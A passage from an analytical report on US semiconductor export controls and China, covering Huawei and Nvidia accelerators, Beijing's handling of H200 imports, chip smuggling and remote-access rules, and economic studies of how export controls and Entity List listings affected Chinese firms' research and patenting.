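| Chip processes | SMIC's N+3, in Huawei phones | Zhejiang Province's targets for 7 to 3 nanometers within five years | – |
| Lithography | Imported DUV machines for advanced chips | – | An EUV prototype, with working chips intended by 2028 |
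| Other factory tools | Chinese machines with about 40% of the home market in etching and film deposition | State investment in tools for stacking memory | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | No Chinese production in volume | CXMT's HBM3, due in the first half of 2026 | Starting yields of 20% to 30% |

Of the two main gaps, China is closer to closing the one in high-bandwidth memory. CXMT unveiled DDR5, the current generation of ordinary working memory, in November 2025, so it has the basic technology. For high-bandwidth memory, it must also connect stacked chips with thousands of tiny vertical wires. The brokerage Guoyuan Securities, cited by Li, wrote in December 2025 that CXMT would begin mass production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026 using packaging technology similar to SK Hynix's. SK Hynix had by then moved on to the more advanced HBM4. The third round of the state chip fund is trying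 to fill the equipment gap. TrendForce reports that one of the fund's larger investments, 450 million yuan, went to a Chinese firm developing machines that bond memory chips into stacks.

EUV lithography is much further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype machine. According to Li's summary, the team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines and used parts from older, second-hand ones. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028. Beijing has not commented, and no outsider is known to have tested the machine.

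If the report is accurate, the controls failed to stop the transfer of experienced people and sample equipment, two of the things that mattered most in the nuclear cases. But a prototype is far from a production machine, which has to print more than a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, with lines in almost exactly the right place. A prototype that depends on second-hand ASML parts also does not yet show that Chinese companies can make those parts themselves.

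## Chinese AI accelerators since October 2022

The United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI accelerators to China in October 2022. By 2026 it was allowing sales of some good ones again, but the Chinese government was keeping most of them out. Chinese companies continued developing their own accelerators throughout. This is a case of a supplier partly lifting its ban while the excluded state's domestic program was still under way.

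### The rules and the chips made to fit them

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes American controls as a series of barriers that blocked advanced AI chips, then the software and machines for making them, and then the components for building those machines.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits, one on arithmetic speed and the other on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 and H100 chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered versions in China as the A800 and H800. The change made it harder to spread one calculation over thousands of chips but had little effect on the speed of each chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

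In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and relied on computing power. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main limit was 4,800. Lower limits applied to chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise replace a large chip with several small ones.

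Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fewer computing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory. This made it better at running a finished model (inference) than at training a new one. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to fetch a large part of the model from memory, so slow arithmetic matters less.

The US government reversed its policy on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that it would need a special licence to export the chip there (Caixin Global 2025, list of restrictions). Three months later it said it would approve the licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. It approved them in August in return for 15% of the proceeds.

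The US government also tried to limit Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in 2024 and tightened the rules for contract manufacturers such as TSMC in January 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips would violate American export controls, because it had concluded that Huawei developed them in breach of those controls. Beijing later called this "bullying", according to NDTV.

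The biggest relaxation came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines whether he had the legal authority to do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials would now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so Washington was now willing to license chips at more than three times its 2023 limit.

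Under the conditions, an exporter could ship no more than half as many of each type of chip to China and Macau as it had shipped to American customers. It also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of every shipment. TSMC therefore had to send the chips from Taiwan to China through the United States, and the US government collected a 25% duty when they arrived there, according to Tom's Hardware. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

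### Why Beijing held back the H200

Very few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. When Nvidia reported its second-quarter results that summer, the small batches it had begun to ship made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

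Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000, but Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. In July, The Information had reported that total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training models and to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

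Beijing had been promoting Chinese chips since at least 2014, but its regulators were still trying to secure Nvidia's products in 2020, when they used an antitrust review to require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In 2025, after Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

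American denial may explain this change. ServerNews, drawing on The Register, writes that the H20 ban alarmed Beijing, which started pushing companies toward domestic accelerators while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell the H200. Mint reported that in September 2026 Eric Xu, the Huawei chairman who had credited American pressure with the growth of China's chip suppliers, told an audience that a slightly less advanced chip was better than "living in constant uncertainty" over whether the Americans would sell. If Chinese officials share that view, a new offer from Washington does little to restore their confidence in American supply, because Washington reversed itself on the H20 within three months and could do so again.

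Huawei's progress may also explain China's restrictions on Nvidia chips. In 2020 a ban on Nvidia would have left Chinese companies with very little to buy, whereas by 2025 they could use Ascend chips for at least some of their work. The reported conditions for the H200 fit this explanation well because they allow imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and protect the inference market, where domestic chips can compete. A government worried only about the next cut-off might have let companies stockpile as many H200s as possible, although a large stockpile would have given Chinese programmers less reason to adapt their software to domestic chips.

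Some of Beijing's resistance to the H20 may be bargaining. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing could use its objections to press for more advanced chips, and reports that China was also seeking looser controls on high-bandwidth memory.

China's policy of self-reliance is older than the American controls on AI chips, so the controls did not cause it. But they probably turned that policy into purchasing restrictions sooner than Huawei's products alone would have justified. The H20 ban also gave Chinese companies a new reason to accept that they might have to buy domestic chips.

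### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei's current accelerators belong to the Ascend 950 family. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, each later generation is supposed to have twice the computing power of the one before. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei also announced the Atlas 960E SuperPoD. Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026) gives its claimed speed as 8 exaflops, or 8 million trillion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. That is about 1,950 trillion for each of the system's 4,096 chips. The table uses the promised doubling to estimate the speeds of the generations before and after.

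| Accelerator | First available | Peak 8-bit operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | About 2,000 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | About 1,000 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Early 2027 | About 1,950 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | About 3,900 trillion |

If Huawei keeps to its schedule, its chips will match the H100's arithmetic speed about five years after Nvidia first shipped the H100. According to Mint's comparison of the two companies' specifications, Huawei's planned chips fall short of the best ones Nvidia was selling in September 2026. These comparisons use the manufacturers' published theoretical peaks, which are higher than the speeds users get.

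Huawei may do better on memory, at least in its planned specifications. The Ascend 970 is supposed to have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second, more than twice the bandwidth limit that Washington set for chips such as the H200. But export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest foreign high-bandwidth memory. The Ascend 950 family is the first to use memory designed by Huawei, and the company has said little about how this memory is made or in what quantities.

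Software has been another obstacle. Most developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving them to another company's chips takes work. Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, says this barrier has weakened over the past 18 months because newer kinds of model depend less on features specific to CUDA. HiSilicon has a commercial interest in making this claim, but DeepSeek's behaviour lends it some support. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has published tools that help other developers use the Ascend 950.

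Chinese chipmakers have also started adapting their software before a model is released. When China's SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026, chips from more than ten of them could run it the same day, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). Global Times is a state-run newspaper with a patriotic line, and the model's name suggests it is small. The same article cites CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, which found that companies still face high costs when they move models between platforms. Having so many domestic suppliers may make that problem worse, since each kind of chip needs its own adjustments.

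### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. To train a large model, engineers divide the calculation among thousands of chips, which each work on a part and exchange results before the next step. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Huawei, which has long experience with telecom equipment, developed a networking system called UnifiedBus that lets chips in different racks exchange data directly, without translating it between formats.

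The number of weaker chips needed to replace one stronger chip depends on their relative speed and on how much of the time each kind does useful work. For a chip with speed *s* compared with its rival's, and useful shares *u* for the weaker chip and *U* for the stronger one, the number is

$$n = \frac{1}{s}\times\frac{U}{u}$$

Suppose a weaker chip is half as fast as a stronger one and does useful work 40% of the time, compared with 45% for the stronger chip. A buyer would then need 2.25 weaker chips to match each stronger one. If each chip drew the same power, the same calculation would also use 2.25 times as much electricity, before counting the extra cables, switches and cooling.

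Those percentages are invented, but Huawei's figures for the Atlas 960E show how much power the connections alone can use. About 5,500 of its new optical units replace some 48,000 conventional ones, which Huawei says saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 12 conventional units replaced and 134 watts saved for every accelerator in the system. Huawei can reduce the power its connections use, but so can Nvidia, which uses a similar technique.

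Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks such systems are narrowing the "effective gap" between Huawei and Nvidia. This is plausible for a customer who can get enough chips and electricity. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 AI systems to over 370 customers, so buyers evidently find them useful. But some data-center operators warn that the software and communications for such large clusters are hard to get right. Linking also uses more chips for the same work, and Huawei admits it can't make enough.

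### Market shares and what they measure

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them (34%) and Huawei 572,000 (28%), according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. A year earlier Huawei had shipped just over 300,000.

Four other Chinese companies had smaller shares, with Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, at 7%, Cambricon at 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin at 4% and Hygon at 3%. T-Head has an advantage because Alibaba can install the chips in its own cloud and do the software work itself, so customers don't have to do either. More than 650 outside customers were using its Zhenwu chips this way by August 2026, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Cambricon, an independent chip designer, appeals to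 customers who want a specialist supplier.

Together, Huawei and these four companies supplied 47% of the accelerators shipped. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, or roughly 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by about half that number. IDC's growth rates imply that the whole market grew by only about 5%, so the Chinese companies were mostly replacing Nvidia's chips rather than adding to the country's total supply.

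IDC counted chips, not computing power, and only those sold in China. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 gives a better idea of relative output. If the other four companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, their sales would bring the Chinese total to less than 7% of Nvidia's. If every remaining accelerator in IDC's count were also Chinese and equally powerful, the total would still be under 10%.

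In late September Huawei claimed that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. It published no sales figures, and nobody has independently verified the claim, as Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out. IDC's figures still put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Huawei was catching up quickly and could have passed it over the summer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has said that American restrictions reduced his company's share of the Chinese market to effectively nothing. He wanted Washington to lift the restrictions, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the 34% share IDC reported for Nvidia. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones, so part of the disagreement may be about definitions.

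Morgan Stanley expects domestic companies to have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. It forecasts a $67 billion market, which would give them about $58 billion in sales. The forecast may well be right, but domestic makers could reach that share with poor products if Washington and Beijing both kept Nvidia's chips out, so it would not prove that Chinese chips had caught up.

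### A shortage that Beijing could ease

Chinese companies were short of computing power in the autumn of 2026. Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Demand was growing much faster than the supply of new chips. Global Times reported that China used an average of about 500 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) a day in June 2026, almost four times as many as in December 2025.

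Buyers also rushed to order a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules still allowed. Although they had access to Huawei's chips, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, or about $35 billion in total. Nvidia had designed the cards for workstations, but the companies wanted them mostly for inference. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Nvidia had warned partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. The orders probably overstate real demand, because customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

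The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have greatly reduced the shortage. They outnumbered all the accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of the year, and each had about twice the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950. Beijing accepted the shortage rather than approve the imports, which guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a market. American denial had first given those chipmakers customers, and the Chinese government was now doing the same, to the detriment of Chinese companies that needed the chips.

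Leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models mainly on Nvidia chips. The Straits Times reports that they made more use of domestic hardware to run the models after training. DeepSeek, for example, planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for this purpose in a new data center in Inner Mongolia. By the estimates above, these would match about 80,000 H200s in arithmetic speed, making the project substantial even by American standards.

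This division of labor makes technical sense because training can require thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and a fault in one can interrupt the whole run. Inference is easier to split into separate jobs, so a company can move some of its customers' questions to Chinese chips and keep using Nvidia's for the rest. Manufacturers also earn revenue from inference chips and learn what goes wrong in everyday use, which could help them build better training chips later.

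### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Some of the computing power available to Chinese companies does not appear in sales figures. Smugglers bring in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed the company to sell to China for data centers. Nobody has a reliable count, but The Straits Times describes the amounts as modest, and prices support this. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in the autumn of 2026, and the rising price of H200 servers suggests that smuggling fell far short of demand.

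Renting chips abroad was easier because it was mostly legal. A Chinese company could, for instance, use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center without importing them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such arrangements through a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Commerce Department finally acted against renting on 16 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings. A TechCrunch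 calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would be more than 100 times as large.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A foreign data center's operator needs an American licence to start using them to serve a Chinese company above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get one. The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies. It left out commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what to show people.

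Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule's main aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Officials probably thought the amounts were significant, since they wrote such a complicated rule, but there is no good public estimate of the total. Renting was probably more useful than smuggling for training large models, because a foreign data center could offer thousands of properly connected chips, along with support and spare parts.

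Smuggled servers and chips rented abroad both raise China's usable capability without adding to its independent capability, but Washington can cut off the rented chips more easily. A smuggled server keeps working after its supplier is caught, whereas a Chinese company that rents thousands of chips abroad could lose access to all of them when the 90 days end in February 2027.

### How far Chinese models trail

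Estimates usually put Chinese AI models months behind the best American ones, while Chinese chips are four or five years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek drew wide attention to this contrast in January 2025, when its chatbot reached the top of Apple's download charts and surprised analysts by matching American competitors.

But DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, so its success was evidence of what Chinese researchers could do with weakened American chips, and very little evidence of what they could do with Huawei's. Later models that Chinese companies trained on H20s, smuggled Blackwells or rented foreign computers are also very little evidence of how good Huawei's chips are. Researchers can also make up for weaker hardware with more efficient methods, and they can learn from published papers and from the answers that American models give. The gap between Chinese and American models could therefore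 stay small even if Chinese accelerators did not improve.

If American companies expanded their data centers faster than Chinese companies did, American models might also pull further ahead even as each new Ascend chip came closer to its Nvidia equivalent. A model's test scores don't measure how many people its developer can serve, which depends on the number of chips as well as their quality.

A leading model trained entirely on Chinese accelerators would be better evidence of progress in chips. A Chinese industry analyst told Global Times that some domestic clusters can now handle both a model's main training and the later stages that refine it. Even a leading model trained on those clusters would not show how independent China had become, because some of their accelerators may contain processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

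## What happened to Chinese firms cut off from US technology: the 2007 rule and the Entity List

The histories of Huawei and SMIC show what those companies did after Washington cut them off, but not what they would have done otherwise. Economists have tried to estimate that by comparing large numbers of Chinese firms that lost access to American technology with others that kept it. Their results conflict. Importers affected by a 2007 US rule patented more than similar importers that were not. Firms that Washington later put on the Entity List patented less than similar firms in one study, and in another they spent no more on research.

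### An accidental comparison group

In July 2006 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to stop civilian goods from helping China's armed forces. Its list of physical goods covered 77 of the six-digit categories that customs services use to classify trade. After public comments, officials reviewed the goods for their military use, the size of American exports and whether China could buy them elsewhere, and dropped 18 categories. The final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59, which included jet engines, machine tools, lasers and telecom equipment. Exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for a military use. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties and avoided risky sales, so the rule affected civilian firms too.

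Liu and colleagues counted a Chinese firm as affected if it had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007. The comparison firms had imported at least one of the 18 dropped categories and none of the controlled ones. The sample had 10,382 firms and ran from 2000 to 2013. For each outcome, the difference-in-differences estimate is essentially

$$(\text{affected}_{\text{after}}-\text{affected}_{\text{before}})-(\text{comparison}_{\text{after}}-\text{comparison}_{\text{before}})$$

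The full calculation also adjusted for events in each county and year, and for firms that were already growing fast or doing a lot of research.

By these estimates, imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. R&D spending rose by 49.1%, patent applications by 41.3%, and the number of inventors named on them by 30.4%. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and patents in other fields by 41.6%, so the firms did more than try to replace what they had lost. Almost all of this evidence comes from private firms, because the sample contained few state-owned ones.

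The estimated fall in imports is probably too large. By definition, the comparison firms had bought none of the controlled goods before 2007, so their purchases could only rise. The affected firms had all bought some, and since companies do not buy a lathe every year, their purchases would probably have dropped even without the rule. The sharp break in 2007 also coincides with the end of the period used to sort the firms. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by also comparing products instead of firms. Those estimates suggest a fall too, but they are barely statistically significant because there are only 77 product categories. The rule very likely reduced imports, but it is uncertain by how much.

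This flaw does not affect the innovation estimates, because Liu and colleagues did not sort the firms by their research. But those estimates are still relative to the comparison group. If affected firms hired inventors away from comparison firms, research would rise in one group and fall in the other, and the estimate would count the move twice even though China as a whole had gained nothing.

### What a 41% rise in patents means

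Only 12% of the firms filed a patent in a typical year before 2007. That makes percentage changes awkward, because a rise from zero has no percentage and zero has no logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore transformed the data with the inverse hyperbolic sine:

$$\operatorname{asinh}(y)=\ln\left(y+\sqrt{y^2+1}\right)$$

This is zero when *y* is zero and behaves like a logarithm when *y* is large. To turn an estimated effect β back into a percentage, they started from *m*, the average of the transformed data before 2007:

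$$\text{percentage change}=\frac{\sinh(m+\beta)}{\sinh(m)}-1$$

(The formula in the paper's appendix is slightly different, apparently by mistake, but the published percentages match this one.) For patents, *m* is 0.24 and β is 0.096, which gives 41.3%.

This is not a 41.3% rise in the average number of patents. If 12% of firms had patents and the transformed average across all firms was 0.24, the patenting firms averaged 2.0 on the transformed scale. That is about 3.6 patents each, so the true average across all firms was more than 0.4. How much a first patent counts also depends on the transformation. Here, a firm going from no patents to one adds as much to the transformed average as a firm going from 10 to 24.

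The estimated effect on R&D spending depends on the unit in which spending is measured. The R&D data appear to be in thousands of yuan. Converting them to yuan would multiply every positive figure by 1,000 and leave the zeros unchanged. Because the share of firms reporting any R&D rose by 3.6 percentage points, the estimated effect would grow by about 0.036 × ln(1,000), or 0.25, from 0.395 to about 0.64. The headline increase would then be about 90% instead of 49%, with no change in actual spending.

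In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study of the Entity List, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) deal with this problem by asking separately whether a firm patents at all and how much it patents if it does. The study of the 2007 rule also has figures on the first question, and they are easier to trust than its percentage changes. The share of firms filing any patent rose by 2.8 percentage points from a base of 12%, and the share filing one related to the controlled goods rose by 1.1 points from about 2%. Those gains are worthwhile, but they sound much less like a surge than the percentage changes do.

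### Which results survive other comparisons

Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other comparison groups. For the first, they matched each affected firm with an unaffected firm that had similar sales, staff, research and patents before 2007. For the second, they used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the comparison firms and years that best reproduce the affected firms' earlier trend.

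| Amount of | Main comparison | Matched firms | Synthetic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | Rise | No clear effect | Rise |
| All patents | Rise | Rise | No clear effect |
| Patents related to controlled goods | Rise | Rise | Rise, weakly significant |
| Other patents | Rise | Rise | No clear effect |
| Active inventors | Rise | Rise | Rise, weakly significant |

The lack of a detectable R&D effect among matched firms is weaker evidence against the main result than it seems. Before 2007, 83% of these firms already reported R&D, compared with 32% in the main sample, so few could start doing R&D. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the main one. The synthetic method requires data for every year, which cut the number of observations by about two-thirds and made small effects harder to detect.

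The result for patents related to the controlled goods is the steadiest on innovation itself, but it coincided with a general boom in Chinese patenting. Cao and colleagues report that Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022. A firm that imported machine tools was probably more likely to file machine-tool patents than a firm that imported textile machinery, one of the dropped categories. The boom could therefore have raised the count of "related" patents more among affected firms, even without the rule.

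Chinese policy could have had a similar effect. If Beijing was favoring telecom equipment and jet engines over textile machinery for its own reasons, the affected firms would have received more help anyway. Liu and colleagues checked whether state ownership, market concentration, trade or tariffs could explain their results, and none did. They did not check subsidies in the same way.

Affected firms did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group, although that estimate is only weakly significant, and their capital fell by 5.7%. They also had more patents granted, which is some evidence against simple copying. But patents do not show that a firm has replaced a lost import, because examiners do not test whether a factory can make the invention reliably at a reasonable price. Xiong and Chen, who studied Chinese high-tech firms under later controls, argue that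 patenting surged while economic returns and technical independence remained limited.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patenting led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Blanding and Wen's (2026) article about the research is titled *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, a much bolder claim than a study of one 2007 rule can justify.

### The suppliers' 361%

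Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese manufacturers that supplied the affected importers and worked in the industries that make the controlled goods. These suppliers' related patents rose by 361%, the largest increase in the study. The increase was about 0.07 patents per firm per year on a base near 0.02, or roughly one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers.

The 361% increase is sensitive to rounding because the base is so small. It corresponds to a base of exactly 0.02, but any figure from 0.015 to 0.025 rounds to 0.02, so the increase could be anywhere from roughly 290% to 480%. The share of suppliers filing any related patent in a given year rose by 4.4 percentage points, or about 58 of the 1,321 affected suppliers. Their R&D spending and total patents did not rise significantly, so they may have redirected their research more than they expanded it.

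A bigger problem is that the suppliers in 2007 are unknown. The tax invoices that link buyers and sellers begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues applied the 2014 links to the earlier years. By then, importers that had lost an American supplier had had seven years to find a Chinese one, and would naturally have chosen firms that had developed the right products. Companies that tried to make a substitute and failed would not appear among the 2014 suppliers. The comparison firms could still import their goods, so they had less reason to look for innovative suppliers at home. Part of the increase may therefore reflect importers' choice of suppliers rather than suppliers' response to the rule.

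### Research spending after a listing

The United States added 411 Chinese organizations to the Entity List between 2018 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang examined how this affected manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Companies with higher revenue per worker and larger subsidies were more likely to be on the Entity List, so Hayakawa and Yang compared companies on it with similar companies that were not.

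They found no increase in R&D spending in the year of the listing or the year after. Their estimates make an average rise of more than about 7% unlikely in either year. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of firms reporting R&D rose sharply within two years of the 2007 rule, so the short period does not explain the whole difference between the results.

Other studies had found that firms on the Entity List became more innovative. Hayakawa and Yang cite three from 2024 (Anwar et al., Shen et al. and Hu et al.) and suggest that the apparent gain came from a common measure of innovation, R&D spending divided by total assets. This ratio can rise without any extra research if a firm's assets shrink. For example, if a firm spends 10 a year on research and its assets fall from 100 to 80 after it is listed, the ratio rises from 10% to 12.5%.

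A fall in assets does raise the ratio, but it may not explain the earlier findings. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6% when they used matched firms, which would raise the ratio by only about 6%, and they found no significant fall with two other methods. Some of the earlier studies also found an increase in patents, which a fall in assets cannot produce. Hu's team also found higher R&D spending in one estimate, but that estimate did not account for how Washington chose its targets.

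Chinese government money probably helped listed firms keep up their research. The subsidies they received rose by about 23% in the first year, mainly for firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Firms that could still hope for licences built up inventories instead. Studies of sanctions on Russian companies after 2014 found that the state compensated the targets, while other domestic borrowers found credit harder to get. If something similar happened in China, the comparison firms were hurt too, and comparing listed firms with them would understate the harm of a listing.

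### Fewer patents where American partners left

Cao and colleagues linked the Entity List to a worldwide patent database. They kept the roughly 28,000 Chinese firms that had patented in at least three years since 2006 and studied those that the United States listed between 2013 and 2019. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than matched firms. The drop was 14.0% when patents were weighted by later citations. They also found a drop when they used a method that can handle zero counts and when they looked only at firms that were already patenting.

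The entire decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before the listing. Listed firms with no such partners did not patent less, and by some measures they patented more. After a listing, firms had fewer American and European co-inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies, but the new partners do not seem to have made up for the loss. The strongest Chinese firms lost less, as did firms in industries where China was already close to the frontier or relied mostly on Chinese inventors.

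Patents can fall by more than research does. A listed firm that can no longer sell in Europe has less reason to patent there, and one that expects further sanctions may prefer to keep its methods secret. A listed firm might also register inventions through a new company that is not on the list. Cao and colleagues included affiliates named on the list but could not include companies that nobody had connected to the listed firm.

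### Smaller firms that stayed in business

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, who work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, studied company accounts in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026). They estimate that over the five years after a listing, revenue was 58% lower than it would have been otherwise, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. They found no significant effect on solvency. By the earlier arithmetic, a 36% fall in assets would raise the ratio of R&D to assets by more than half if research spending stayed the same.

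These losses are hard to reconcile with Hayakawa and Yang's results, even in the first year, when Albertson and colleagues found a 35% fall in revenue and Hayakawa and Yang found almost no change. The samples differ a lot. Albertson and colleagues included private companies, whereas Hayakawa and Yang studied only publicly traded ones, which are usually large and may have better access to credit. Hayakawa and Yang also counted a company as sanctioned if another member of its business group was on the Entity List, although American rules do not automatically extend to such companies. Including firms that could still buy American goods would make the average effect look smaller.

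Albertson and colleagues could use only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organizations on the list, because the others lacked enough data. A firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, which excluded firms that failed quickly, so the finding that listings did not bankrupt firms means little. The study does not measure research, but research might suffer because a company that has lost a third of its revenue has less to spend on replacing American parts.

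### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the firms lost | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Certain American goods, from 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the rule | More R&D and patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Most controlled American supplies, after a listing in 2013–2019 | Unlisted firms with similar patents | Fewer patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | The same, after a listing in 2018–2022 | Similar unlisted firms on stock exchanges | No change in R&D |
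| Albertson and colleagues | The same, mostly from 2018 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Lower revenue, assets and employment |

The type of control probably explains much of the conflict. The 2007 rule made certain goods hard to buy but did not name the Chinese importers as threats, so they could keep their American research partners and most of their customers. A listing covers nearly everything a firm might buy under US export rules and can frighten off its partners. Albertson and colleagues suggest that customers may also see a listed firm as a risk. A firm that loses access to a component has a reason to do research, but the research is harder if it also loses partners and revenue. Han, Jiang and Mei likewise describe how separating American and Chinese technology can push firms to innovate but also reduces the shared knowledge that helps domestic innovation.

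Evidence from American tariffs supports this explanation. The tariffs make Chinese goods harder to sell in the United States without withholding any technology. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* that Chinese firms more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents. Losing a market seems to reduce innovation, and a firm put on the Entity List can lose markets as well as suppliers.

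In the study of the 2007 rule, firms that had patented before responded more strongly than those that had not, and patents also rose in the matched sample, where most firms already had some. This evidence doesn't support the idea that the rule mainly turned beginners into patent holders, while the listings hit experienced firms that had less room to improve. The types of patents each study counted may matter more. Liu and colleagues included utility patents, which Cao and colleagues left out because patent offices have different requirements for them and some do not grant them at all.

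Firms' incentive to innovate also depends on whether they can buy foreign substitutes. After the 2007 rule, other countries did not replace the American goods that Chinese importers had lost. But *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that when the United States later restricted chip-industry products, the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese factory that can switch to a Japanese machine keeps running, but it has less reason to help a Chinese toolmaker improve.

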